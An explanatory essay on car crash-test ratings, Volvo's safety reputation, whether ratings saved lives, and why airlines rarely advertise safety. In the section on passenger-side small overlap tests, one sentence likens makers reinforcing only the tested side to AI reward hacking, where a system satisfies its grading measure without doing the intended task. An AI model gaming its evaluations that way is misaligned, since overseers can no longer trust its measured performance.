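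The IIHS grades cars using a crash test it introduced in 1995. Engineers run the car at 40 mph into a barrier with a crushable aluminium face, which hits only 40% of the car's width, on the driver's side. This is harder on the car's structure than a full-width crash because a smaller area has to absorb the energy. The forces are about the same as in a collision between two cars of equal weight, each travelling at just under 40 mph.

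A dummy the size of an average man sits in the driver's seat, with sensors in its head, neck, chest and legs. For the head, engineers calculate the Head Injury Criterion (HIC) from the acceleration, measured in multiples of gravity (g), over the worst interval of up to 15 milliseconds:

HIC = (length of interval in seconds) × (average acceleration over the interval)^2.5

If the head undergoes a steady 60 g for 15 milliseconds, the score is 0.015 × 60^2.5, or about 418. At 80 g for the same duration, it is about 859. IIHS rates a score up to 560 as good and one above 840 as poor, so increasing the acceleration by a third moves the score from the best band to the worst. The formula raises acceleration to the power of 2.5 because the danger to the brain rises much faster than the force.

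Engineers grade the neck, chest and legs in a similar way. They also measure how far the crash pushed the dashboard, pedals and other parts into the cabin, and review film of how the dummy moved. They combine the results into a single grade of good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

Since the 2006 model year, IIHS has also given a Top Safety Pick award to cars that do well across its tests. *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race* (Duong and Scott, 2025) describes how the institute combined eight separate results into one award. For 2018, a car needed a good grade in five tests, an "advanced" system for preventing frontal crashes, and at least an acceptable grade for its headlights. The headlight requirement was new for 2018.

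The simple grade leaves out important information. The National Academies pointed out that testers crash only one car of each model because of the cost, so nobody knows how much the score would vary in a repeat test, and the published scores don't include this uncertainty. Frontal scores are comparable only between vehicles of similar weight. A small car and a large pickup can both earn the top grade, though the people in the pickup would be much safer if the two collided.

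Duong and Scott argue that leaving weight out of the rating is good for the public. Heavier vehicles protect their occupants partly by increasing the danger to people in other cars, and a rating that rewarded weight would encourage buyers to choose them. Duong and Scott estimate that under such a rating, buyers would choose vehicles 7 pounds heavier for each 100 pounds added to the average vehicle on the road.

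### Do awards sell cars?

If buyers already knew how safe each car was, publishing crash test results would change nothing. *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives* (2014) therefore takes a response to the results, by buyers or makers, as evidence that the market had lacked information.

In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced a harder crash test, in which only the outer edge of the car's front hits the barrier. It surveyed dealers to see whether the results affected sales. IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013) compares sales in the week before the results with sales in the week after.

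| Model | Grade | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo S60 | Good | Up 41% |
| Subaru Forester | Good | Up 14% |
| Jeep Patriot | Poor | Down 2% |

Dealers reported these figures, and the body that published them wants its ratings to matter. A week is also too short for the survey to show whether some customers bought a car they would otherwise have bought a month later. *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* reports that interest in the Patriot did not change after its poor grade, so a maker with a bad result seems to have lost very little, at least at first.

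Duong and Scott have much better evidence. They used registrations of new vehicles in Texas from 2014 to 2019, when the award's criteria changed every year. A car with weak headlights, for example, could win in 2017 and miss out in 2018 with the same test results. By holding each car's results constant, they could separate the effect of the award from the effect of being a safer or better-made car. The award raised a model's sales by about 11%, which would take a typical model from 0.6% of the market to about 0.66%. As a check, they applied the criteria of earlier years to the same cars and found no significant effect on sales.

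Part of the 11% increase in sales comes from advertising, since makers and dealers promote their awards heavily, but that matters little to a car maker deciding whether to pay for a stronger frame. Suppose a model sells 100,000 cars a year without the award and the company earns $2,000 on each additional car. The award would bring in $22 million a year, enough to cover about $200 of extra safety equipment on every car sold. This is convergence in the strict sense, because the tests require more than the law does.

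But the result also shows that buyers follow the label more than the safety behind it. IIHS published the separate test grades all along, so anyone who had read them had no reason to change their mind when the institute moved the threshold for an award. Makers therefore have a strong incentive to meet the award's requirements and a much weaker one to improve anything else. Most of the extra sales presumably come from rival models, so the 11% is weak evidence of how much more buyers as a whole would spend on safety.

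A rating also stops being useful once nearly every car gets the top grade, so the rating bodies make the tests harder. IIHS introduced its 2012 test after finding that, in cars with good grades in the 1995 test, nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that seriously injured or killed belted people in the front seats were at the outer edge of the car. Its 2025 awards required at least an acceptable grade in an updated version of the 1995 test, with a second dummy in the back seat, where protection had fallen behind the front. In late 2024, NHTSA decided to add four driver-assistance technologies to its programme, including automatic braking for pedestrians. Under Euro NCAP's 2026 rules, crash protection is one of four parts of the rating, alongside safe driving, crash avoidance and what happens after a crash.

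## How did Volvo make safety its brand, and what did it gain?

Volvo became known for safety before buyers had crash ratings, so they had to take many of its claims on trust. Its best-known evidence was the three-point seat belt. On 13 August 1959, a dealer in Kristianstad, Sweden, took delivery of a Volvo PV544, the first car in the world with three-point belts as standard equipment.

### Bohlin's belt

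Nils Bohlin designed the three-point belt after moving to Volvo from the aircraft industry, where he had worked on ejection seats. Most belts then had only two anchor points. A lap belt let the chest and head swing forward and could cause severe internal injuries in a fast crash, according to HISTORY.com's *U.S. patent issued for three-point seatbelt*. A diagonal belt held the chest but let the hips slide.

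Bohlin joined a lap strap and a diagonal strap at a low anchor beside the seat. Volvo Cars' *Volvo's three-point safety belt turns 50* describes the shape as a V pointing at the floor. The low anchor pulls the lap strap down as well as back, so it stays on the hip bones and doesn't ride up over the stomach when the body is thrown forward. The pelvis and chest, which can bear the most force, then take the load. People could also fasten the belt with one simple movement, which mattered because so few of them wore belts at the time.

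Vattenfall, the Swedish state power company, worked on seat belts before Volvo did. In the early 1950s it had about 1,500 vehicles and a rising number of road accidents among its staff. When it asked its vehicle suppliers for seat belts, they replied that belts would frighten motorists, much as GM argued in America. So two Vattenfall engineers, Bengt Odelgard and Per-Olof Weman, developed a diagonal belt themselves, partly by dropping cars with dummies inside from a crane. Vattenfall began fitting it in 1956. Stig Lindgren, a surgeon who advised the company, knew Volvo's new chief executive, Gunnar Engellau, and put the idea to him. Some Volvos had the Vattenfall belt as standard in 1958, a year before Bohlin's belt.

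Vattenfall maintains that its research was the basis for Volvo's three-point belt as well. *The seat belt* (Andréasson and Bäckström, 2000), a history that Vattenfall published, counts the three-point design as part of the company's own development work, which it handed over to industry in 1959. Vattenfall has as much interest as Volvo in claiming the credit. But the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* says the office was unsure whether to grant Bohlin a patent, because another three-point belt already existed.

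Volvo let anyone use its three-point seatbelt design for free, giving up royalties but keeping the credit, as Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962* explains. The royalties would have been small at first, because hardly any other carmaker wanted belts. They could have become valuable once American law required belts in every new car, but a rival facing a large bill might have challenged the patent, whose novelty was in doubt. Volvo also kept its test results and its engineers' experience, which competitors could not copy from the patent.

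Volvo often says that the belt has saved more than a million lives. This is its own estimate, based on general and in-house statistics, and it covers belts in every make of car. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office attributes a much lower figure to Volvo, "hundreds of thousands".

### Why buyers believed it

In 1967 Volvo presented a study of all 28,000 accidents involving its cars in Sweden over a year. It found that seat belts reduced injuries by about 50 to 60%. Ford had reached a similar figure in 1955 from 162 cars. Volvo's larger sample made its result much harder to dismiss as luck, though drivers who wore belts may also have driven more carefully.

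Volvo made this kind of research permanent in 1970 by setting up an accident research team, which has since studied more than 43,000 cars and about 72,000 occupants, according to Volvo Cars' *Safety*. Volvo also gave customers new equipment they could see: a rear-facing child seat in 1972, side airbags in 1994, a blind-spot warning in 2003 and automatic braking for pedestrians in 2010.

Advertising linked Volvo's name with safety in America. The New York agency Scali, McCabe, Sloves made Volvo's advertisements for 23 years, and by 1990 the account was worth $40 million a year. Ford, by contrast, had dropped safety from its advertising within months of introducing it. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, Volvo's long spending gave buyers a reason to trust its claims, because the company would lose the value of that spending if its cars proved unsafe.

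Volvo's small size probably helped too. If talk of crashes put people off cars in general, as GM feared, almost none of the lost sales would have been Volvo's. Volvo also didn't need to persuade most drivers. The 14% of Ford's 1956 customers who put safety first were too few to decide whether Ford outsold Chevrolet, but a similar share of American buyers would have been more than enough for Volvo.

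### The monster truck

In October 1990 Volvo began showing a commercial on American cable television in which Bear Foot, a pickup truck with enormous tyres, drove over a row of about ten cars. It crushed every cabin except that of a Volvo 240 estate. The voice-over said that the Volvo had "ruined an otherwise perfect car-crushing exhibition" on 12 June (Baue, *Volvo Cars of North America*). The slogan was "a car you can believe in".

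Volvo's agency and a production company had faked the exhibition in Austin, Texas, using three second-hand Volvos whose roofs they had reinforced, first with wooden beams and later with steel. They also cut the roof pillars out of the other cars. Someone tipped off the Texas attorney general, Jim Mattox, who investigated and sued.

Volvo withdrew the commercial after about three weeks. In a settlement it paid Texas $316,250 for its investigation costs, and it bought apology advertisements in 19 Texas newspapers, the Wall Street Journal and USA Today. A senior vice-president said the company "feels pretty dumb", according to Deseret News' *Volvo admits staging advertisements for the car that you can believe in* (1990). He described the commercial as a dramatisation of a real event in Vermont in 1988, and said Volvo had learned of the modifications only about a week earlier. Mattox replied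 that labelling it a dramatisation would not have made it legal in Texas.

The Los Angeles Times' *Volvo Agency Steps Down Over Ad Flap* (1990) reports that Volvo also said the crew had altered the cars for safety reasons. The agency said it had not approved the changes, but it still resigned the account, losing by far its largest client. In 1991 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, fined Volvo and the agency $150,000 each.

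Volvo's two payments came to $466,250, or a little over 1% of what it spent on American advertising in a year. Fines that small would hardly deter a large company, so the main risk was to the premium its reputation earned. Ivan Preston, a marketing professor, warned that a company caught like this is "stuck with a reputation for lying" even after it starts telling the truth.

Volvo responded by backing its advertising with stronger evidence. It announced commercials based on figures from the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurers' research body. For a crash commercial in 1991, the film crew signed statements that they had used no tricks, and two employees of the Los Angeles Dodgers baseball team checked the cars' speed with the radar guns they normally used on pitchers. The Los Angeles Times' *Volvo Makes Smash Return* also quotes a sceptic, Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety,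 who pointed out that the Volvo crashed at 30 mph when most government tests used 35, and that the commercial showed a rear impact although side impacts killed three times as many people.

Volvo's safety image survived the fraud. AutoTrader.ca's *Marketing Vehicles* (2025), a column about advertising, reports that students asked to sum up Volvo's message still shout "Safety!" One likely reason is that customers learned Volvo's agency had rigged a demonstration for an advertisement, but learned nothing bad about how a Volvo protects people in an ordinary crash. If they had discovered a hidden defect in the car, the damage might have been much greater.

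### What the reputation earned

It is harder to say how much money the reputation made. A good test would compare the price of a Volvo with that of a rival car of the same size, equipment and crash-test results, because the name could then explain any difference. Sales and profits alone can't show the reputation's effect, because they also depend on styling, exchange rates and other factors.

The best sales figure is the 41% rise that dealers reported for the S60 after the insurers' harder crash test of 2012. But the S60's good grade was new information from an outside body, so the rise reflects the value of a good result more than that of Volvo's name. Advertising unrelated to safety could do at least as well. The AutoTrader.ca column reports a 70% jump in monthly sales of the XC60 after a Super Bowl promotion that invited people to say on Twitter who should get a free car.

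The prices paid for Volvo's car business are not much clearer as evidence of what its reputation for safety was worth. Ford bought the business in 1999 for about $6.5 billion and agreed in 2010 to sell it to the Chinese car maker Geely for $1.8 billion. The loss shows that a famous name for safety could not protect the value of the business, but it doesn't show that safety had become worthless, because Ford was selling after a financial crisis that had hurt most of the industry.

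Volvo's safety image may have put some buyers off. CarAdvice's *Milestones* says Australians thought Volvos were chic in the 1960s but later saw them as ugly cars for bad drivers. Newspaper readers complained that Volvo owners felt so well protected that they took no care around anyone else, and motorcyclists wore stickers reading "Volvo Aware Rider". In 1988 Toyota advertised its heavy LandCruiser with the slogan "Protect Yourself From Volvo Drivers". CarAdvice believes that mothers switched to the LandCruiser, although it may have been among the least safe vehicles on the road. CarAdvice gives no sales figures, and Volvo's boxy styling also hurt its image, but the story suggests that a company can become so closely tied to safety that people assume it offers little else.

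### A shrinking lead

Rivals adopted most of Volvo's inventions. Volvo Cars' *This is not a Volvo* uses this as a selling point, telling drivers of other makes that there is a little bit of Volvo in their cars. The company gets credit for its past inventions, but a customer choosing a new car today gains nothing from Volvo having had side airbags first.

Crash ratings reduced Volvo's lead further. When buyers could not compare the safety of different cars, Volvo's decades of research and advertising gave them a reason to trust it, and a newcomer would have needed years to build the same trust. Published ratings let any maker quickly show that its car performs well in a crash. Volvo can still gain an advantage when testers introduce a harder test, as it did with the S60, but only until other makers redesign their cars to pass it.

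### Zero deaths by 2020

In 2007 and 2008 Volvo set a goal that by 2020 nobody should be killed or seriously injured in a new Volvo. A Volvo Cars press release called this a "short-term target". In 2016 Volvo's safety chief, Jan Ivarsson, said the goal was achievable, according to CarAdvice's *Volvo safety chief says its 'zero fatality' mission is on track*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Volvo's 2020 pledge* told Americans that the company's cars would be "death-proof".

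Volvo missed its goal of zero fatalities. It says zero was a vision and never a firm target, which is hard to reconcile with its own press release. *Volvo sticks to zero-fatality safety pledge* (Torr, 2023) reports that Thomas Broberg, a safety adviser at the company, had no regrets. He asked which of the journalists in the room Volvo should have chosen to die under a less ambitious goal. Volvo Cars still states the aim on its website, but without a date.

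CarAdvice's *Volvo's 'zero fatalities from 2020' mission a vision, not a target* reports that, by Volvo's own figures, the risk of serious injury to someone in a Volvo that crashed fell from 10% to 2% over about twenty years. But in Sweden between 2010 and 2017, crashes involving recent Volvo models killed an average of 2.8 people a year in the Volvos and 5.0 a year outside them, in other vehicles or on the road. The pledge as Volvo usually advertised it left out the people outside the car, who had not bought a Volvo and could not reward the company for protecting them.

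Broberg named intoxication, distraction and speeding as the main remaining causes. Crash protection can do little about these, so Volvo began to restrict how its customers can drive. It now limits all its cars to 180 km/h (112 mph), which also protects people outside the car. Volvo Cars acknowledges that the limit has been controversial, with critics questioning a car maker's right to impose one. InsideEVs quotes the company as saying it would go ahead "even if this means losing potential customers".

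If Volvo really did expect to lose money on the limit, it chose safety at the expense of profit. But the loss was probably small, because few roads allow 180 km/h and the announcement brought Volvo attention as a company that takes safety seriously. *Auti ove marke ne mogu voziti brže od 180 km/h*, a Croatian news article from 24sata, says the limit has not seriously harmed Volvo's market position because its customers care more about safety and comfort than top speed. The article gives no sales data to support this.

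### Lidar and losses

Volvo's electric EX90, introduced in 2024, came with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light and works in the dark. Volvo had said lidar would help reduce severe crashes by 20%. The company first made the sensor optional, then removed it from the EX90 and the ES90 for the 2026 model year. Electrek's *Volvo set to ditch LiDAR for 2026* (2025) reports that the supplier, Luminar, disclosed the change in a filing after missing an interest payment.

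Volvo blamed Luminar for failing to meet its contract. However, Volvo had already decided to make lidar optional before ending the contract, and The Drive's *Volvo has dropped Luminar and lidar for 2026 models* quotes its reasons: customer demand, a wish to sell the cars to more people, and supply risk. Volvo insists that the cars are just as safe without the sensor, but Smy points out in *Volvo drops safety tech it said could reduce serious crashes* that it did not explain the effect on particular functions. Customers can't tell whether the cars have lost some protection, other equipment has made up for it, or the 20% was too optimistic in the first place. The EX90 received five stars from Euro NCAP at about the same time, and someone who looked only at that rating would not know that Volvo had removed lidar.

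Crash ratings also leave out dangers such as battery fires. In March 2026 Volvo recalled cars in the United States because their high-voltage batteries could overheat and catch fire. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V103* (2026) records the interim remedy of limiting charging to 70% until Volvo could replace the affected battery modules.

Volvo has had little money to spare for extra safety. In the third quarter of 2026 it had an adjusted operating loss of 3.7 billion Swedish kronor ($373 million), compared with a profit of 5.8 billion a year earlier. Mannes (2026), in *Volvo Cars to cut 2,500 jobs as third quarter swings to loss*, attributes its troubles to Chinese competitors, American tariffs and weak demand for electric cars. Revenue fell by 23%, and Volvo has cut capital spending by about 30% from its 2024 peak, according to 孙 (2026), in *沃尔沃新增50亿瑞典克朗成本削减计划*, a report in a Chinese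 business newspaper. None of these causes suggests that buyers stopped believing Volvo's cars were safe, but buyers were apparently unwilling to pay enough for that safety to offset a price war.

Volvo still develops safety features, and in August 2026 it announced new hazard alerts for the EX60 and EX90. But its launch announcement for the EX60, an electric car meant to bring in many new customers, opened with range, charging speed, performance and price, and mentioned safety later (Volvo Cars, *The car that changes the game*, 2026).

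## Did better crash ratings mean safer roads?

Crash ratings changed which cars people bought and how companies built them. They made roads safer only if highly rated cars protected their occupants better in real crashes without putting other people on the road at greater risk.

### Deaths in well-rated cars

Comparing death rates in cars with good and poor crash ratings can mislead, because cautious drivers may be more likely to choose highly rated cars. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) partly correct for this by counting deaths per crash rather than per car.

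In the side test that IIHS introduced in 2003, a 3,300-pound barrier shaped like the front of an SUV hits the driver's side at 31 mph. In *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes*, Teoh and Lund studied 72 groups of models with standard side airbags, so the airbags alone could not explain any difference between them. They calculated the share of drivers in left-side crashes from 2000 to 2009 who died, then adjusted for driver age and sex and vehicle type and weight. The best predictor of survival was how well the car's structure kept its shape. The dummy's head and neck scores did not predict deaths.

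*Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) is a similar study of the 1995 frontal test, which hits 40% of the car's width. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) covers the 2012 test, which hits only 25%.

| IIHS test | Real crashes compared | Driver's risk of death, good grade against poor | Study |
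|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Left-side crashes | 70% lower | Teoh and Lund |
| Frontal, 40% of width | Head-on crashes between rated vehicles | About 74% lower (range 28 to 91%) | Farmer |
| Frontal, 40% of width | All crashes between two similar vehicles | 34% lower, not statistically significant | Farmer |
| Frontal, 25% of width | All frontal crashes | 12% lower | Teoh and Monfort |

The benefit is largest in crashes that resemble the test. The 12% figure is low partly because federal databases don't identify crashes at the outer edge of a car, so Teoh and Monfort had to include every frontal crash. If edge crashes cause a quarter of the deaths, and a good grade helps only in those crashes, then a 12% overall reduction would mean that a good grade cuts edge-crash deaths by about half.

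All three studies come from the institute that runs the tests. Two outside economists, Harless and Hoffer (2007), tried a different way to separate the car's effect on deaths from the driver's. In *Do laboratory frontal crash test programs predict driver fatality risk*, they compared versions of the same model that had received different ratings over the years, since their buyers probably drive similarly. For passenger cars, the government's star ratings predicted driver deaths well, and so did the IIHS frontal grades in a smaller sample.

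Neither set of crash ratings predicted driver death risk in trucks. Virginia Commonwealth University's *Study Says Crash Tests Predict Driver Fatality Risk in Cars* (2007) reports that trucks with the worst rating had lower driver death rates, on average, than trucks with the best. The researchers urged caution about the IIHS truck result because they had so few models to compare.

### How many lives did the ratings save?

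Deaths of people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% per mile travelled between 1960 and 2012. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, estimated how much of this drop came from the vehicles by applying the measured effect of each safety device to records of fatal crashes. For example, of every 1,000 drivers who died in frontal crashes in cars with 1960 technology, energy-absorbing steering columns would have saved 121. Three-point belts would have saved 42% of the remaining 879, leaving 510 deaths.

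Kahane found that vehicle technology, counting every device, cut the risk of death by 56%. Everything else, including better roads, less drunk driving, better medicine and an older population of drivers, cut it by 57%. Together, they left about 19% of the 1960 risk (0.44 × 0.43). But the 56% includes the effect of growing seat belt use, which was due in large part to state laws, and federal standards covered most of the devices.

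Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, estimated the effect of the institute's own ratings. They calculated that 48,352 more people would have died between 1999 and 2024 if the share of cars with good grades had stayed where it was when each test was new. They attributed about half of the lives saved to the 1995 frontal test. The total averages about 1,900 lives a year, compared with the 40,348 that NHTSA credits vehicle technology as a whole with saving in 2019.

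The IIHS researchers assumed that without the tests, car makers would not have improved the performance the tests measure. That is hard to believe over 25 years, so their estimate is probably too high, although it leaves out lives saved by side airbags that the tests encouraged makers to fit. They calculated that the benefits were worth almost 900 times the $600 million that insurers gave the institute and its affiliate. This ratio excludes what car makers spent on redesigning their cars, which was presumably far more than the cost of testing them.

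### A test that expensive cars failed

IIHS ran its 2012 test on the driver's side only, starting with 11 luxury and near-luxury cars. Claims Journal (2012) reports that only the Acura TL and Volvo S60 were rated good, and the Infiniti G was rated acceptable. Four cars, including the BMW 3 Series, were marginal. The Mercedes C-Class, the Audi A4 and two Lexus models were rated poor, the lowest grade.

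These cars had strong crush zones, but a blow at the corner largely misses those zones. The force goes straight into the front wheel, the suspension and the wall in front of the driver's feet, and often pushes the wheel back into the footwell. The car also slides sideways off the barrier while the driver keeps moving forward, so the driver's head can miss the airbag. In the Lexus IS, parts of the car came up to ten times as far into the cabin as in the Volvo, and the Volkswagen CC's door came off.

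Volvo had been running similar tests since the late 1980s. On the day IIHS published its results, Volvo (2012) put out a press release naming the rivals its car had beaten.

Other makers reacted quickly. *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) describes three kinds of redesign. Engineers reinforced the cabin, added energy-absorbing structures around the front wing, or added parts that caught the barrier and pushed the car sideways away from it. By mid-2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a good grade.

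### The other front seat

In 2016 IIHS ran its small overlap crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all earned good ratings on the driver's side. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three others would have been rated acceptable, the Nissan Rogue and Subaru Forester marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor.

The 2013 RAV4 had also earned a poor grade on the driver's side, and Toyota had since fixed that side. In the 2015 model, the structure came 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's. With the bumper covers off, engineers could see differences between the two sides of the RAV4 and Rogue. The Forester looked the same on both sides but was also much weaker on the passenger's. IIHS thought Subaru had probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's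 side only. Forester dealers had reported a 14% jump in sales after the model's good grade.

Some of the difference had legitimate causes. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's footwell, so no car is perfectly symmetrical. IIHS had also encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models sooner, because every car has a driver and many have no passenger. Passengers were probably no worse off than before the redesign, but they had gained less from it than the grade might have led a family to expect.

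IIHS then gave the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V the older frontal test, from 1995, on the passenger's side, and both did well. Makers sell many of these models in countries that drive on the left, where testers run the older test on the right side of the car. Only IIHS ran the newer test, and only on the left side of the car. The weakness was on the side that the newer test didn't cover. This resembles what AI researchers call reward hacking, where a system satisfies the measure it is graded on without doing the intended task.

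Testing the passenger's side largely solved the problem. IIHS began grading it in October 2017 and required at least an acceptable result for its top award in 2018. According to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017), 10 of the 13 midsize cars in the first group earned a good grade. None was rated marginal or poor for structure, and most of the remaining problems were with airbags. Automakers had known since the 2016 results that IIHS might add the test. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that by 2023 virtually every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

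### Safety at other people's expense

A car can also protect its buyer by being heavy. If two cars of equal weight, each travelling at 40 mph, collide head-on and lock together, each loses 40 mph. If one weighs 4,000 pounds and the other 3,000, the heavier car loses about 34 mph and the lighter one about 46 mph. The extra weight protects the people in the heavier car by shifting some of the crash's severity to the people in the lighter one.

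In *Pounds That Kill*, Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) measured how the extra weight of the other vehicle affects people in the lighter car. According to NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*, the data covered 4.8 million police-reported collisions in eight states, 0.19% of them fatal. For vehicles of a given weight, being hit by one that was 1,000 pounds heavier raised the risk of a death by 40 to 50%. From a baseline of 0.19%, that is roughly one more fatal crash in every 1,200 collisions.

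Anderson and Auffhammer estimate that the accident costs drivers impose on others total $136 billion a year, equivalent to a tax of 97 cents per gallon of petrol. According to a summary of the research in Access Magazine, the extra safety a buyer gets from a heavier vehicle is about equal to the harm it does to others. If so, extra weight mostly shifts danger from buyers to other people. A company can still charge for the added safety because its customers benefit.

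Because crash ratings leave weight out, they neither reward this nor penalise it.

Deaths of pedestrians, who have no car to protect them, rose nearly 80% on American roads, from about 4,100 in 2009 to about 7,300 in 2023. Deaths of people in passenger vehicles hardly changed over the same period, going from 23,437 to about 24,000. NHTSA estimates that total road deaths fell 3.8% in 2024, to 39,345.

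Crash ratings alone can't explain that increase. Most pedestrian deaths happen after dark, often on wide, fast roads, and speed and alcohol contribute too. But vehicle shape also matters. In 2023, IIHS researchers reported that vehicles with bonnets more than 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than vehicles with low, sloping fronts. Almost none of the safety equipment Kahane studied was meant to protect people on foot, and 99% of the lives it saved were those of people inside cars and light trucks.

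Euro NCAP has tested pedestrian protection since 1997. Technicians fire dummy heads and legs at the bonnet and bumper and measure the impact. At first Euro NCAP published the result as a separate score, so a car could do badly and still advertise its stars for protecting the people inside. Since 2009 the pedestrian result has counted towards the overall rating, and a car that does badly enough in that test cannot get five stars. That gives makers a commercial reason to protect pedestrians. European law also sets minimum standards for pedestrian protection, so it is hard to tell how much difference the rating has made.

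The United States has acted later and done less. In September 2024 NHTSA proposed a standard that would limit how badly a bonnet could injure a pedestrian's head, and estimated that it would save 67 lives a year. Two months later it decided to add pedestrian impact tests to its consumer ratings, but as a separate pass-or-fail result that doesn't affect a car's star rating, much as Euro NCAP kept its pedestrian rating separate before 2009.

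### Do protected drivers take more risks?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued, in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, that drivers had cancelled out the benefit of the first federal standards. In his theory, drivers weigh the time they save by speeding against the risk of a crash, so they drive faster when a new car makes crashes less harmful to them. Peltzman projected the earlier trend in death rates into the years after the standards took effect, and found that the actual rates were about the same as the projection. He also found some signs that fewer people had died in cars and more on foot, as his theory predicts, because pedestrians are exposed to the extra speed without getting the extra protection.

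Some later evidence supports a weaker version of this. In their Washington State study, Winston and colleagues found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had used the added safety to travel faster. IIHS credits vehicle design with preventing 7,700 driver deaths in 2012 alone, but the same research implies that without design changes, the risk of death would have risen for more than a decade after 1993. More reckless driving and higher speed limits could both be part of the reason.

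It is much harder to reconcile the numbers with a full offset, in which riskier driving cancels out the whole benefit of safer cars. Kahane's index of the risk due to vehicles, set at 100 for the 1950s, fell from 87 in 1983 to 44 in 2012. If riskier driving had cancelled out that fall, the index for all other factors, including how people drive, would have doubled from 51 to about 101. It fell to 43. Less drunk driving and better medicine helped to lower it and may have hidden some extra risk-taking, but to hide a full offset they would have had to cut the index by more than half.

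If safer cars made people drive recklessly, those cars should also crash more often. In Teoh and Lund's figures, cars with a good side-crash rating had 4.8 left-side crashes a year per 1,000 on the road, and cars with a poor rating had 4.9. This is only a rough check, because the other driver is often to blame for a side crash and the figures aren't adjusted for differences in who buys which car.

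The timing of pedestrian deaths also doesn't fit Peltzman's theory that better-protected drivers take more risks at the expense of people on foot. Pedestrian deaths fell from about 7,000 in 1984 to about 4,100 in 2009, while belts and airbags were making drivers much safer, and started rising only after that.

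## Why do airlines rarely advertise safety?

Airlines did advertise safety when flying was dangerous. In 1929 crashes killed 61 people in the United States, about one for every million miles that passengers flew. Since then the rate has fallen to about one for every two billion miles, according to Fly the Branded Skies' *Why safety isn’t safe*, a blog article on airline advertising. In 1942 the marketing professor John Frederick wrote that surveys showed fear kept more people from flying than cost did. Early advertisements therefore had to sell flying itself, and a claim that flying was safe helped every airline.

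By the 1960s, advertising that touched on safety could end careers. In April 1967 Pacific Air Lines ran a full-page advertisement in the New York Times, written by the comedian Stan Freberg, that was frank about passengers' fears. Within days, the airline's vice-president of marketing and its director of advertising had lost their jobs over it.

In theory, airlines should want to compete on safety. In Savage's model, two identical airlines can compete only on price, so they push fares down to cost. If one is visibly safer, it can charge cautious passengers more while the other sells cheaper tickets to everyone else, and both make a profit. For this to work, the most cautious passengers must value safety about twice as much as the least cautious. Savage thinks tastes probably vary that much, but knows of no study that has measured them.

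### Pan Am and USAir

Pan Am talked about security in the 1980s, when terrorists were threatening American airliners. In 1986 it sought approval for a $5 surcharge on transatlantic tickets to help pay for its security programme (Los Angeles Times, *$5 on Transatlantic Flights*). That September its vice-chairman, Martin Shugrue, described the programme in a letter to the Wall Street Journal. According to the Detroit Free Press (1986), he said that Pan Am X-rayed luggage, had dogs sniff it for bombs, and left behind any bag whose owner missed the plane.

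In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. A court later found that the bomb had been in an unaccompanied suitcase. According to Glen Winn, a security expert interviewed in *Why Airlines Don't Talk About Safety In Their Ads* (Linshi, 2015), Pan Am had advertised itself as the safest and most secure airline, and the bombing persuaded other airlines to stop boasting about safety.

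The taboo on advertising safety predates the Lockerbie bombing, though the bombing may have strengthened it. When The Holmes Report, a public relations trade publication, asked airlines about the subject only months after the bombing, American, Delta and British Airways all said their normal policy was to avoid it. A spokesman for the airlines' trade association said it was historically unusual for an airline to talk about safety on its own.

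USAir broke the taboo on advertising safety in 1994, after fatal crashes at Charlotte in July and near Pittsburgh in September. Airlines usually stop advertising for a time after a crash. Business Travel News' *USAir Sidebar* reports that USAir instead advertised its safety, and wrote to its main corporate customers and travel agencies to answer a critical New York Times article. The advertisements described new safety measures, and Saturday Night Live parodied them with the jingle "We learn something from every crash".

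Pan Am and USAir brought up safety when passengers already had a reason to worry. If most airlines that mention safety are in trouble, passengers may reasonably take the mention as a bad sign, which gives an airline with a good record even less reason to bring it up.

### Too few crashes to compare

An airline that wanted to advertise better safety would struggle to prove it. Suppose that one airline has a fatal accident every 5 million flights on average, another has one every 10 million, and each makes a million flights a year. After ten years, the expected totals are two accidents and one. But there is only about a 61% chance that the safer airline will have had fewer accidents, with a 21% chance of a tie and an 18% chance that it will have had more.

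To see how long a fair comparison would take, think of each accident as the toss of a coin. If both airlines were equally safe, each accident would be equally likely to happen to either of them. If one has twice the accident rate, a share p = 2/3 of the accidents will happen to it. The number of accidents needed to tell these two cases apart is roughly

N = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

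The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference. For p = 2/3, N is about 68. For every million flights each airline makes, the two together have 0.3 fatal accidents, so each would have to make about 227 million flights (68/0.3 million), which would take about 227 years at a million flights a year.

| Comparison | Rates per million flights | Flights needed by each side |
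|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents, one airline twice as safe | 0.2 and 0.1 | About 227 million |
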